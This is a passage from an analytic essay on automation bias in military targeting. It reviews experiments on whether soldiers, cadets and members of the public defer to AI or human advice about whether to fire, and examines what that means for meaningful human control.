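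This works only if the radiologist is fairly confident. If she is unsure and has good reason to trust the software more than herself, there is no contradiction. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that her trust should at least respond to evidence. If she keeps abandoning correct judgements for the software's wrong ones without trusting it any less, she has stopped revising her beliefs properly. They also argue that an institution can gradually weaken people's sense that they are entitled to decide by treating software as objective and making dissent risky.

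The other harm is to the people whom the decision affects. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a person is kept in the loop so that someone can justify this particular decision. An operator who says "the system has generally been reliable" has given a reason to trust the system, but no reason to attack the man in the target area. They also argue that a mistake made through such deference is morally more troubling than the same mistake by a weapon to which people had openly delegated the decision. This seems too strong. An operator who usually defers may still stop a flagrant error, such as an attack on an ambulance, and the victim of a mistaken strike loses just as much in either case. But they are right that an operator who can only cite the machine's record isn't doing the job the army put them there to do.

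Another problem is that Jovchevski and colleagues identify bias by its outcome. They cite a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own answer with the AI's, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as automation bias. But the experts couldn't know in advance which switches would turn out badly, and their reasoning may have been the same in all 67 cases. Since more switches made the estimate worse than better, the experts probably trusted the AI too much. That doesn't show that any particular bad switch resulted from bias, just as a wrongful strike doesn't by itself show that the operator deferred to the machine.

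The third premise doesn't depend on bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom didn't think software for predicting reoffending was particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Similarly, doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system that rates the risk of prescribing certain drugs, may be flagged as "overprescribers". An officer who expects an inquiry after every refusal has the same incentive to agree with the machine, even if they don't trust it.

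Requiring operators to give reasons only when they overrule the machine is especially hard to defend when the machine recommends firing. Given the legal presumption of civilian status, whoever wants to attack should have to give reasons, but this rule reverses the presumption by demanding them only from those who refuse. When the machine recommends holding fire, the same rule works in the civilian's favour. An army could instead require reasons for either choice. Cummings cites a flight-simulator experiment in which people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to justify their strategies and results.

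### Unaided human judgement under stress is also poor

The fourth premise, that approval *stops* being an independent judgement, suggests that people judged well before automation. Cummings gives reasons to doubt this in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

On 14 April 1994, American F-15 fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq when they came across two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. The pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a nearby radar plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller on that plane who was talking to the fighter pilots didn't know. One government investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

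Cummings argues that people under time pressure are prone to biases that keep them from weighing all the relevant information. She thinks it is a mistake to overwhelm operators with information, rush them into a life-and-death decision and call the result meaningful human control. She thinks armed forces will be obliged to use machines if they ever prove better than people at identifying moving targets in war. Her argument fits fairly well with her earlier warning about moral buffers, since both imply that a person who acts at the last moment is a weak safeguard.

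The critics can reply that even a poor judge is useful if their mistakes are different from the machine's. Suppose the machine is right 98 percent of the time and the operator 90 percent, both for real targets and for other objects, and their mistakes are unrelated. They assess 1,000 real targets and 1,000 other objects:

| Who decides | Wrongful strikes | Real targets missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
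| The machine alone, or with an operator who always agrees | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Both, with a strike only if each independently says "fire" | 2 | 118 | 120 |

The independent operator triples the number of errors but prevents nine out of ten wrongful strikes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false alarm is than a miss. The extra 98 misses could be catastrophic if the objects are missiles heading for a city, but many would accept them if the objects are people in a town.

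The operator's 90 percent accuracy is useful only because the operator and the machine make unrelated mistakes. The benefit shrinks if the same shadow in the same picture fools both, and it disappears if the operator gives in to the default. Because people judge badly under stress, independence alone won't make an operator a good safeguard, but it still has some value.

### Control can be exercised earlier

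Cummings also argues that the most meaningful form of control is deciding in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions, and she disputes that control depends on the person who approves the shot.

Cummings's example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. The bomb killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had provided the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process didn't catch the error. Cummings explains that in missions like this, a team picks the target and a senior official approves it after consulting lawyers. The pilot mainly has to get the bomb to the right point in the sky. The pilot can call off the attack if, say, civilians are in the area, but is busy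 flying the plane and watching for enemy missiles. Better control during planning might have prevented the embassy strike, though more human control at the moment of release probably would not have.

If she is right, the fifth premise needs amending. Control may require an independent human judgement, but someone could make that judgement days before the attack. Wood similarly looks for control in the rules that people set for a weapon.

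Cummings limits this argument mostly to fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings and bridges. In 2019 she thought people still had to identify targets that move or appear suddenly, because computer vision was too unreliable. Better software could change that judgement, but it wouldn't let a planner know days in advance who will be standing next to a truck.

A more serious difficulty is that software now helps with the planning. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine how armed forces choose and approve targets and check whether an attack would be lawful. From reports about the Israeli army, they conclude that decision support systems are increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. They argue that these systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences,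 and reject the common view that the systems merely assist people.

Those are the early decisions Cummings relies on. If a program nominates the warehouse, the planning team also has a default choice, and it may have as little time and independent information as an operator at a console. Moving control to an earlier stage therefore helps only if the people at that stage judge for themselves.

### A label on a screen and a name on a list

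The argument leads to very different conclusions for different kinds of recommendation. For example, an operator might be watching live video in clear daylight when a yellow box labeled "rocket launcher" appears around a vehicle. The vehicle fills a good part of the screen, and the operator has a minute to decide and can dismiss the label with one click.

The label probably influences the operator, who will look for launch tubes first and might see them in a load of drainpipes, much as Sharkey's observer sees rifles instead of rakes. But the operator can zoom in, or wait until the truck turns. The modest claim may be true here, since the label will occasionally change a decision, but the strong claim is false because the operator can check the label and can refuse without penalty. An operator who doesn't look is negligent in the way Jovchevski and colleagues describe, but still has control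 and fails to use it.

An operator can check a label against the picture only if the label describes something visible. Sharkey imagines a man firing a rifle at a wolf that is hunting his goats. A hasty observer would take him for a hostile fighter, though a quick look around might show the wolf. The operator can confirm the label "armed man" from the picture. But "hostile" is a claim about the man's intentions, and the operator may need to see the wolf to know that the label is wrong.

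Bo and Dorsey discuss Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to +972 Magazine, generated human targets in Gaza. An officer who receives a list of names from such a system cannot tell from a name whether a man belongs to an armed group. The software infers this from data that the officer may have no time to examine and no other source to check against. Bo and Dorsey cite reports that the Israeli systems were about 90 percent accurate, which means that about one in ten of the people or objects they identified would not be a legitimate target. One intelligence officer spoke of another 36,000 targets waiting. If the same error rate applied to all of them, about 3,600 would be mistakes, and an officer with only the list could not tell which.

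The strong claim looks right here, because the name is the default and the officer can't check it. Refusing may also be risky. Bo and Dorsey quote another scholar's warning that the speed and volume of recommendations create "a climate of risk where recommendations are not to be ignored". It is hard to see how approving a bare name could satisfy the legal duty to verify targets.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the officers in this case couldn't reasonably have verified the names, they didn't suffer from automation bias, because that requires contrary evidence within the person's reach. They think the resulting deaths would be examples of wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. Training can make officers more sceptical, but an officer given only a name must still approve it on trust or reject it on a guess. Those who designed the process would be to blame, and they are also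 the ones who could fix it.

Defenders of the Israeli army dispute this account. An article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, maintains that the army uses AI only to gather intelligence early in the targeting process, and that other people later corroborate the information and legal advisers review the attack. If the army follows these procedures, others can still stop a mistake that the officer with the list misses.

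How much the later stages of review help depends on what information the reviewers have. An analyst with a fresh drone feed or an informant's report might discover that the software has picked the wrong man. A lawyer who has only the file that the software helped compile can judge whether the attack would be lawful if the file is correct, but cannot check whether it is.

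## Experiments on whether people follow automated advice to fire

The critics' fourth premise, that an operator's approval stops being an independent judgement, is a claim about behaviour, so experiments can test it. In most of the relevant experiments, a person gives an answer, a machine recommends one, and the person answers again. Because these experiments record the person's first answer, which records of real targeting lack, researchers can count how often people switch to the machine's answer when it differs from their own.

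Published rates of deference to automated advice range from 3.9 to 67 percent. Part of that gap reflects a real difference in behavior, because people defer much more when they can't check the advice. The rest comes from researchers counting different things.

### Advice that nobody could check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found the highest rates. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemy fighters or a tilde for friendly civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its answer, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

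The robot disagreed with participants in half of the rounds, whether or not they were right, so its opinion was worthless. Participants didn't know this, although the robot had told them that it was fallible and that the final decision was theirs. To make the task feel serious, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths too, so never firing wasn't a safe option.

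The first experiment had 135 students, who met either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and its physical presence made no difference. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, with 423 American adults online, participants reversed their identification in 67.3 percent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. A machine that displayed its verdict in a text box was almost as persuasive as an animated humanoid that talked and gestured. Both falls in accuracy apply only to the rounds with disagreement, so accuracy over the whole task fell about half as much.

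Participants changed their answers because the robot contradicted them, not just because they were asked a second time. They were also asked twice when the robot agreed with them, and then they kept their first answer about 98 percent of the time. Another person's disagreement might have had the same effect, but these experiments had no human adviser.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and participants clearly did trust the robot more than its real accuracy warranted. It is less clear that they were unreasonable. In the first experiment, those who reversed their first answer had rated their confidence in it at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Someone who is nearly guessing gives up little accuracy by following a machine that seems competent, and in the second experiment participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

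Twelve rounds were probably too few for participants to infer from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they could have. If a participant is right 72 percent of the time and a good machine 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in about four of the 12 rounds. This robot disagreed in six. A good machine would disagree at least that often in about one session in six, so six disagreements are only weak evidence that a machine is faulty.

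These experiments therefore show what people do when they have only a faint memory to compare with a machine's answer. That is closer to the position of an officer with a list of names than to that of an operator watching a truck in daylight. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not try to model how armed forces really identify targets.

Participants were more willing to follow the robot's advice to call off a strike than its advice to launch one, which is mildly reassuring. In both experiments, the odds of reversing the first answer when deciding whether to fire were a little over twice as high for people who had first answered "enemy" as for those who had first answered "civilian". In war, this tendency would prevent some strikes on civilians but also leave more enemies unharmed. However, these participants had just looked at pictures of civilians and bomb damage. An officer whose superiors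 count the targets he produces might show the opposite tendency.

### Advice that people could check

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave participants more information to judge by. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. An adviser then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested, and whether it was right.

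Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. That figure includes people who rightly abandoned a wrong answer, so it isn't an error rate. On average, participants had correctly identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, even with no time limit and nothing hidden. Those who got all five right changed their answer after AI advice in 18 percent of rounds, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

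Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. In their model, people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. However, these rates include some switches that corrected wrong answers.

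Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 respondents to the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Their main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the survey respondents did so in 9.0 percent.

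These percentages understate how often people deferred to wrong advice. They come from 20 of 516 trials for the cadets and 143 of 1,592 for the public, and those totals match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, right or wrong. The advice was right about half the time, so about half of those rounds gave participants no chance to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also built a statistical model using only the trials with wrong advice. It predicts that cadets followed the advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, about twice the original percentages.

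Even the higher figures understate how often people gave in when the advice contradicted them, because wrong advice contradicts only those whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If they did equally well in the easier timed rounds, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a correct answer about 11 percent of the time and the public about 35 percent. These estimates are rough, since people may have done better or worse when timed, but they come closest to measuring effective authority.

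A bigger problem is that the article's figures for algorithm aversion look too high. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that both groups were much more prone to aversion than to automation bias. But only about half of the trials had correct advice. The cadets' 229 reported rejections would therefore mean that they rejected almost nine in ten pieces of correct advice, which is hard to believe of people who were otherwise fairly sensible.

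The likely explanation is that the researchers defined following advice as switching to it. A cadet who correctly answers "enemy", gets the same answer from the AI and keeps it has not switched, and so appears to count as having rejected the advice. If cadets were right as often as in practice, about 200 of the 229 rejections were like this. That leaves perhaps 30 real refusals of good advice, not many more than the 20 cases in which cadets followed bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer, but it also seems to count agreement with the machine as rejection.

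The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is better supported, since it persists after the researchers control for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. They suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it, but accept that they can't prove this. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts somewhat against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. The cadets were also all at one American academy in 2025, whereas the public sample came from nine countries in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets may simply have tried harder at a task that resembled their future job.

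Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that it was still being tested, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to rely more on a tested system, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets were trusting a description, as real operators often have to, and such trust is justified only if the description is accurate.

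### Human and machine advisers

In the aircraft experiments, people mostly deferred to a human analyst as readily as to an AI, which suggests that the shift of authority comes from advice in general and has little to do with machines. Cadets switched almost equally often after AI and human advice, and so did the young public sample. In the full nine-country survey, people switched most often for a human analyst with extensive training, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suspect that people expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than an inexperienced analyst.

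All of those advisers were lines of text that participants had first seen seconds earlier. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets instead worked with an assistant for three months. During command-and-control exercises, it helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats. The study randomly assigned 41 cadets a robot assistant and 21 a human one.

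At the end, the cadets faced a moral dilemma about a war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, which would kill about 4 million. After their first choice, the assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and they chose again. The same assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

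After the first recommendation, 48.8 percent of the cadets with a robot assistant changed their choice, as did 47.6 percent of those with a human assistant. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the assistant gave the opposite advice. About two-thirds of the cadets ended with their original choice. Almost all of the others ended up protecting civilians more than they had at first, so the advice to sacrifice civilians had little lasting effect.

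No group of cadets chose a second time without advice, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the advice from the effect of being asked again. But people who reconsider only because they are asked again should change their choices in both directions, and nearly all the changes after the first recommendation followed it, as did every change after the second. The cadets may also have taken the recommendation as a hint about the answer their instructors wanted, which is harder to rule out. The recommendations also drew attention to a reason, first the total number of deaths and then the number of civilian deaths. A printed reminder of the same reason might have changed as many cadets' choices without any adviser. A comparison group that read such a reminder would help settle this.

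The near-identical percentages are also imprecise, because the human group had only 21 cadets. The true difference between the advisers could plausibly be about 25 percentage points in either direction. The result is good evidence that a robot can influence such choices, but much weaker evidence that it influences them exactly as much as a person does.

The cadets' explanations show the risk of relying on what people say about their trust in machines. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Cadets with a robot adviser questioned whether it could understand morality, which nobody with a human adviser did, yet the two groups changed their minds at about the same rate. Very few said that they simply followed the recommendation. Tossell and colleagues take this as a sign that the advice changed how cadets weighed the considerations, and that they were not blindly obeying. That may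 be right, but people often misjudge what changed their minds.

Wolff, in a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, also found that AI and human advice had a similar influence on people's answers to nine non-military moral dilemmas. Participants followed advice to respect a moral rule, but advice to sacrifice some people for the greater good had little effect on them. The cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study did respond to advice to sacrifice some people, at least until they received the opposite advice.

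These results support the view that an unsure person tends to defer to any adviser who seems competent, and they weaken the idea that people are especially deferential to machines. Software can still spread errors more widely than a human adviser, because an army can install the same program at every console. A program that habitually mistakes tractors for launchers would mislead every operator who defers to it, whereas an analyst with the same flaw would affect only the targets he proposes.

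None of these experiments tested both a question of fact and a question of values. People can have good reason to defer to a machine on the first but not the second. A machine may well be better than a cadet at telling aircraft apart, and its record can show this, but there is no comparable record for how many soldiers' lives a civilian's life is worth. If people defer about equally on both, as these scattered results hint, their deference doesn't depend much on whether the machine's record justifies it.

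### Attack decisions and the feeling of responsibility

Operators can also hand over part of a decision by no longer feeling that it is theirs, even if they decide the same way. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) examined both what people decided and whether they felt the decision was theirs. Military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They decided without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one.

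In the morally difficult cases, the AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions. This suggests that whoever sets the software's level of caution also has some say in when operators attack, even if the operators' orders stay the same. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either the aggressive or the conservative AI, so they weren't just disowning attacks they had made on the aggressive AI's advice.

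A small pilot with a similar task, *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), gives an idea of the size of such effects. In it, 31 Belgian cadets saw a simplified radar screen with allied troops and, in most rounds, one enemy. Leaving the enemy alone would cost five allied lives, but an attack could kill allies who were nearby. The cadets had three kinds of help: a display marking the danger area, the same display with a risk scale, and the display with a recommendation to attack or hold. The system recommended whichever option would kill fewer allies on average. If an attack exposed ten allies to a 30 percent risk, the expected loss was three, so the system recommended attacking. With 20 allies at the same risk, the expected loss was six, so it recommended holding.

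Cadets attacked in about 54 percent of the difficult cases, and the kind of help had no statistically significant effect on how often they attacked. They chose the option with the lowest expected losses slightly more often with the recommendation (95.8 percent of all rounds) than with the risk scale (92.6 percent). But their average sense of responsibility, on a scale from −100 to 100, fell from 84 with the basic display to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was not statistically significant, so the clear drop is from the basic display to either kind of extra help.

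The recommendation in this pilot was never wrong by the task's own arithmetic, so the experiment can't show whether cadets would have resisted a bad one. It does show that felt responsibility can fall a good deal while behaviour hardly changes. This fits Cummings's idea of a moral buffer, but it also means that how responsible operators feel is a poor guide to who determined the outcome. The effect might matter more over time if operators who feel less responsible begin to check less carefully, but a session with three blocks of 45 decisions is too short to find out.

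Both experiments also tried to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something through one's own actions, without asking about it directly. People tend to perceive the delay between an action and its effect as shorter when they acted deliberately, so the researchers asked cadets to estimate the delay between their key press and a tone. In morally difficult cases, this measure suggested a weaker sense of agency in the pilot but a stronger one in the later study. Salatino and colleagues report a flaw in how their program assigned the delays, which may explain the conflict. Until someone resolves the conflict, the cadets' direct reports are the better evidence, even though people may adjust their answers to look good.

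### Why the rates differ so much

The rates are easier to compare as shares of the cases in which the adviser disagreed with the person. Holbrook and colleagues reported their results this way. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted the participant about half the time, however good the participant was. If almost nobody changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, the rate of switching after a disagreement was about twice the rate across all rounds with advice.

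| Experiment | Rate as reported | What the reported rate covers | Switches per disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, 135 students | 58.3% | Rounds in which the robot disagreed | 58% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, 423 adults online | 67.3% | Rounds in which the robot disagreed | 67% |
| Horowitz and Kahn, about 9,000 adults | 23% | All rounds with advice | Up to about 46% |
| Kahn and colleagues, 236 cadets | 14% | All rounds with advice | Up to about 28% |

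The last two rows cover both human and AI advice, and both harder and easier rounds. The cadets' figure is the least certain, because the article gives their overall switching rate as 14 percent in its summary statistics but 6.5 percent in its text. If the lower figure is right, they switched in about 13 percent of disagreements. With either figure, the apparent gap between 67 percent and 4 percent shrinks considerably, but a real difference remains.

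Whether people could check the machine's answer probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two experiments. Holbrook and colleagues' participants could not look at the symbol again, so the machine's answer was the only new evidence they had. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare what they saw with the guide, and most of those whose first answer was right kept it when the AI contradicted them. This supports the distinction between a label that can be checked and a bare name on a list, but only indirectly, because the experiments also differed in their participants, adviser and story. A cleaner test would give the same people the same targets and vary only whether they could look again.

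Even within a single experiment, people defer to the machine more when they are less certain. Holbrook and colleagues' participants gave way more often when they had been less confident. In the nine-country survey, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and those with poor practice scores switched more than those with good ones. Deferring more when uncertain is not irrational. People seem to lean towards whichever source they believe is better, which isn't always the machine, as Douer and Meyer's students showed. They can be wrong by overrating either the machine or their own judgment.

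Skill may matter as much as attitude. West Point cadets did much better on the practice task than the young public sample, so they had more correct answers to stick with and probably more reason to do so. Yet individual practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice after the researchers controlled for group, possibly because five practice aircraft are too few to measure a person's skill well. Something else about the cadets, such as their training or motivation, may also have made them harder to sway.

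These experiments support the critics' modest claim. Advice changed a substantial share of decisions, including decisions about whether to kill in a simulation, and some of the changes were for the worse. Support for the strong claim, that a recommendation by itself ends independent judgement, depends on whether people could check the advice. People who could not check it followed the machine in most disagreements, but when checking was possible, even untrained members of the public mostly kept their correct answers, and cadets did so in roughly nine cases out of ten. That is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, though a one-in-ten failure rate would be alarming if each failure were an air strike.

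### Experienced operators, real stakes and long shifts

These studies tested students, cadets and members of the public, but no one who identifies targets for a living. Experienced people might be more willing to overrule a machine because they have better grounds for doing so, or less willing because they have learned that it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers and with mid-career and senior officers, whose training differed from that of today's cadets.

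Nobody's life depended on the answers, either. Holbrook and colleagues gave their students course credit and paid their online participants $4.50. The West Point cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the points in their course. Real stakes might make people check more carefully, but they might also make people more eager to share the blame with a machine, especially if their superiors expect an explanation for every refusal. These experiments didn't include that pressure, so they don't test the critics' third premise.

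The tasks were also short. Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments made 10 or 12 decisions, and the median cadet at West Point finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. The cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study spent three months with their adviser, but the researchers measured its influence on one dilemma at the end, not on the hundreds of routine judgements before it. An operator near the end of a night shift has been looking at similar pictures for hours, and tiredness could affect both whether they look again and what they notice if they do.

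The artificial error rate may be the most important difference. In the drone and aircraft experiments, the advice was right only about half the time. No army would knowingly buy such a system, and operators who learned the results of their decisions would soon notice the errors. A more realistic system would be right 95% of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, presumably because they stop looking for mistakes. If so, experiments with random advice could underestimate how often operators would miss an accurate system's rare errors, even if they overestimate how often those errors would occur.

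## Whether labels shift decisions less than recommendations

The claim that even a limited automated role undermines human control implies that shrinking the role further won't help much. If operators defer to whatever appears on the screen, a program that only labels a truck is nearly as dangerous as one that tells them to fire at it. But if software influences operators less when its role is smaller, an army could avoid much of the danger by buying software that only labels objects.

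Most of the experiments on robot advisers and aircraft identification can't show whether labels shift decisions less than recommendations, because they didn't give some people a label and others a recommendation. Salatino and colleagues' small pilot came closest, but its recommendations were never wrong.

### Labels on a video feed

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), published by the Australian Army, reports a direct test of labels. Officer cadets played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission from 500 metres away. In each video clip, a stranger approached one of the colleagues and eventually produced an object, which was a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. Cadets could shoot with a mouse click or let the clip run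 out after about 20 seconds. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and the briefing warned that civilians in the area also carried weapons. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot the people with a rifle or gun and spare the others.

Each cadet saw 12 clips. Some had labels that imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial program that draws a box around an object and names it. About half of these labels were wrong. The other clips had no labels.

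The first round had 54 cadets, and the labels made no detectable difference. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it and tested another 27 cadets. Labels again had no statistically significant effect. These are the shares of correct decisions:

| Footage | Correct label | Wrong label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (54 cadets) | 78.6% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
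| Blurred (27 cadets) | 69.4% | 72.2% | 66.7% |

The paper reports these percentages for the rifle-and-camera clips alone, but they average to its totals for all clips, so they almost certainly cover both series.

In the clear footage, cadets did 2.3 percentage points worse with a wrong label than with none. The difference isn't statistically significant, but there could still be a real effect. If we treat every decision as independent, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 10 points worse to 6 points better. That range rules out deference as strong as Holbrook and colleagues found. If the cadets had given up correct judgements for wrong labels 58 percent of the time, as Holbrook's students did when the robot disagreed, their accuracy would have fallen by about 45 points. But the range doesn't rule out an effect like the one at West Point, where cadets followed wrong advice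 about 8 percent of the time, according to the researchers' model. An army would want to know if wrong labels led to eight fewer correct decisions in every hundred.

The results of the blurred round are even less certain. For a man in uniform with a rifle, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision is 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label. (The published coefficients imply about 72 percent with no label, but the discrepancy makes little difference here.) A gap that size would matter a great deal in war, but it isn't statistically significant. Only about 14 decisions in the whole round involved that man without a label, so the estimate depends mostly on other clips. If the figure with a wrong label really was 87 percent, the figure without a label could be anywhere from 48 to 88 percent, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors.

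The gap is also odd because false information seems to have helped. This may well be chance. Or the box may have drawn the cadets' eyes to the man's hands, and they then ignored the text. If so, a label can influence an operator who doesn't believe it.

The cadets' main weakness was shooting at the man with the camera. When he wore a uniform and was wrongly labelled, the model estimates a 32 percent chance that a cadet would correctly hold fire in the clear footage and a 20 percent chance in the blurred footage. The researchers had chosen an oddly shaped camera because soldiers meet unfamiliar objects in war. They describe the cadets as hesitant to shoot, on the grounds that they were right 96 percent of the time when they should have held fire and 69 percent when they should have fired. Those numbers fit the other results only if they mean that 96 percent of the decisions to hold fire and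 69 percent of the decisions to shoot were right, which would mean the cadets shot too readily. A correct label should have been most useful with the camera, but the model estimates only the average effect of labels across both objects, so it can't show whether correct labels prevented any of these mistakes.

The cadets had good reasons to ignore the labels. The researchers had told them that labels could be wrong, and many of them said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. They also had time to look for themselves, and some found the clips too slow. In a shorter account of the study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add that people may be more comfortable relying on their own eyes than on an unfamiliar tool.

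Yet the cadets often thought that the labels had affected them. In the blurred round, they said that 45 percent of wrong labels had affected their decisions negatively and 22 percent positively. They were also very confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones, and were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage. Both kinds of self-report are weak evidence of how the labels affected their decisions.

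Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical worry about such software is unwarranted or at least premature. This conclusion is reasonable for simple scenes in which operators trust what they see, and the researchers limit it to roughly those conditions. But none of the cadets received a recommendation, so the study can't show that labels influence people less than recommendations do.

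### Experiments that compared the two

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, compared labels with recommendations in an aircraft identification task. An aid gave people either status information, which described the aircraft, or a recommendation about what to do. Wrong recommendations hurt performance more than wrong status information did.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, also varied how reliable the aid was. Eighteen people decided which friendly unit should attack which enemy unit. One kind of aid only organised the relevant information, while three others recommended what to do. The aids were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. When the more reliable aids made a mistake, recommendations reduced accuracy more than information did. When the less reliable aids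 made a mistake, both kinds reduced accuracy. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to give users information instead, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

A later study with the same task gives a better idea of how much damage a wrong recommendation can do. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) tested 100 people, half with each of two genetic profiles. The aim was to find a genetic difference in automation bias, but the combined figures for both groups are useful here. Participants had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous of three enemy units and one of six artillery units to attack it. The aid displayed an answer such as "E2-A3", and participants could click a button to see the distances it was based on.

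Unaided, participants chose correctly about 83 percent of the time. With an aid that was right 80 percent of the time, they averaged about 89 percent, but that includes many cases in which the aid gave them the right answer. When the aid was always right, they reached about 94 percent. If they did equally well whenever the imperfect aid was right, they must have chosen correctly in a little under 70 percent of the cases where it was wrong. Wrong recommendations would then have lowered their accuracy by around 15 points compared with working alone, even though they could check the evidence with one click. Wrong labels lowered the Australian cadets' accuracy far less, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

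*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) pooled 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance, but people did worse when it failed and were less aware of their situation. These problems were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. This is the best evidence that the size of the machine's role matters, and it counts against the critics' claim that even limited automation undermines human control.

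Cummings (2004) raised a similar concern about urgent military decisions in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, arguing that once people accept a computer's solution, they tend not to look for evidence against it, and that time pressure can make this worse. Her Tomahawk experiment fits that argument, but it doesn't show that wrong labels would have done less harm than wrong recommendations.

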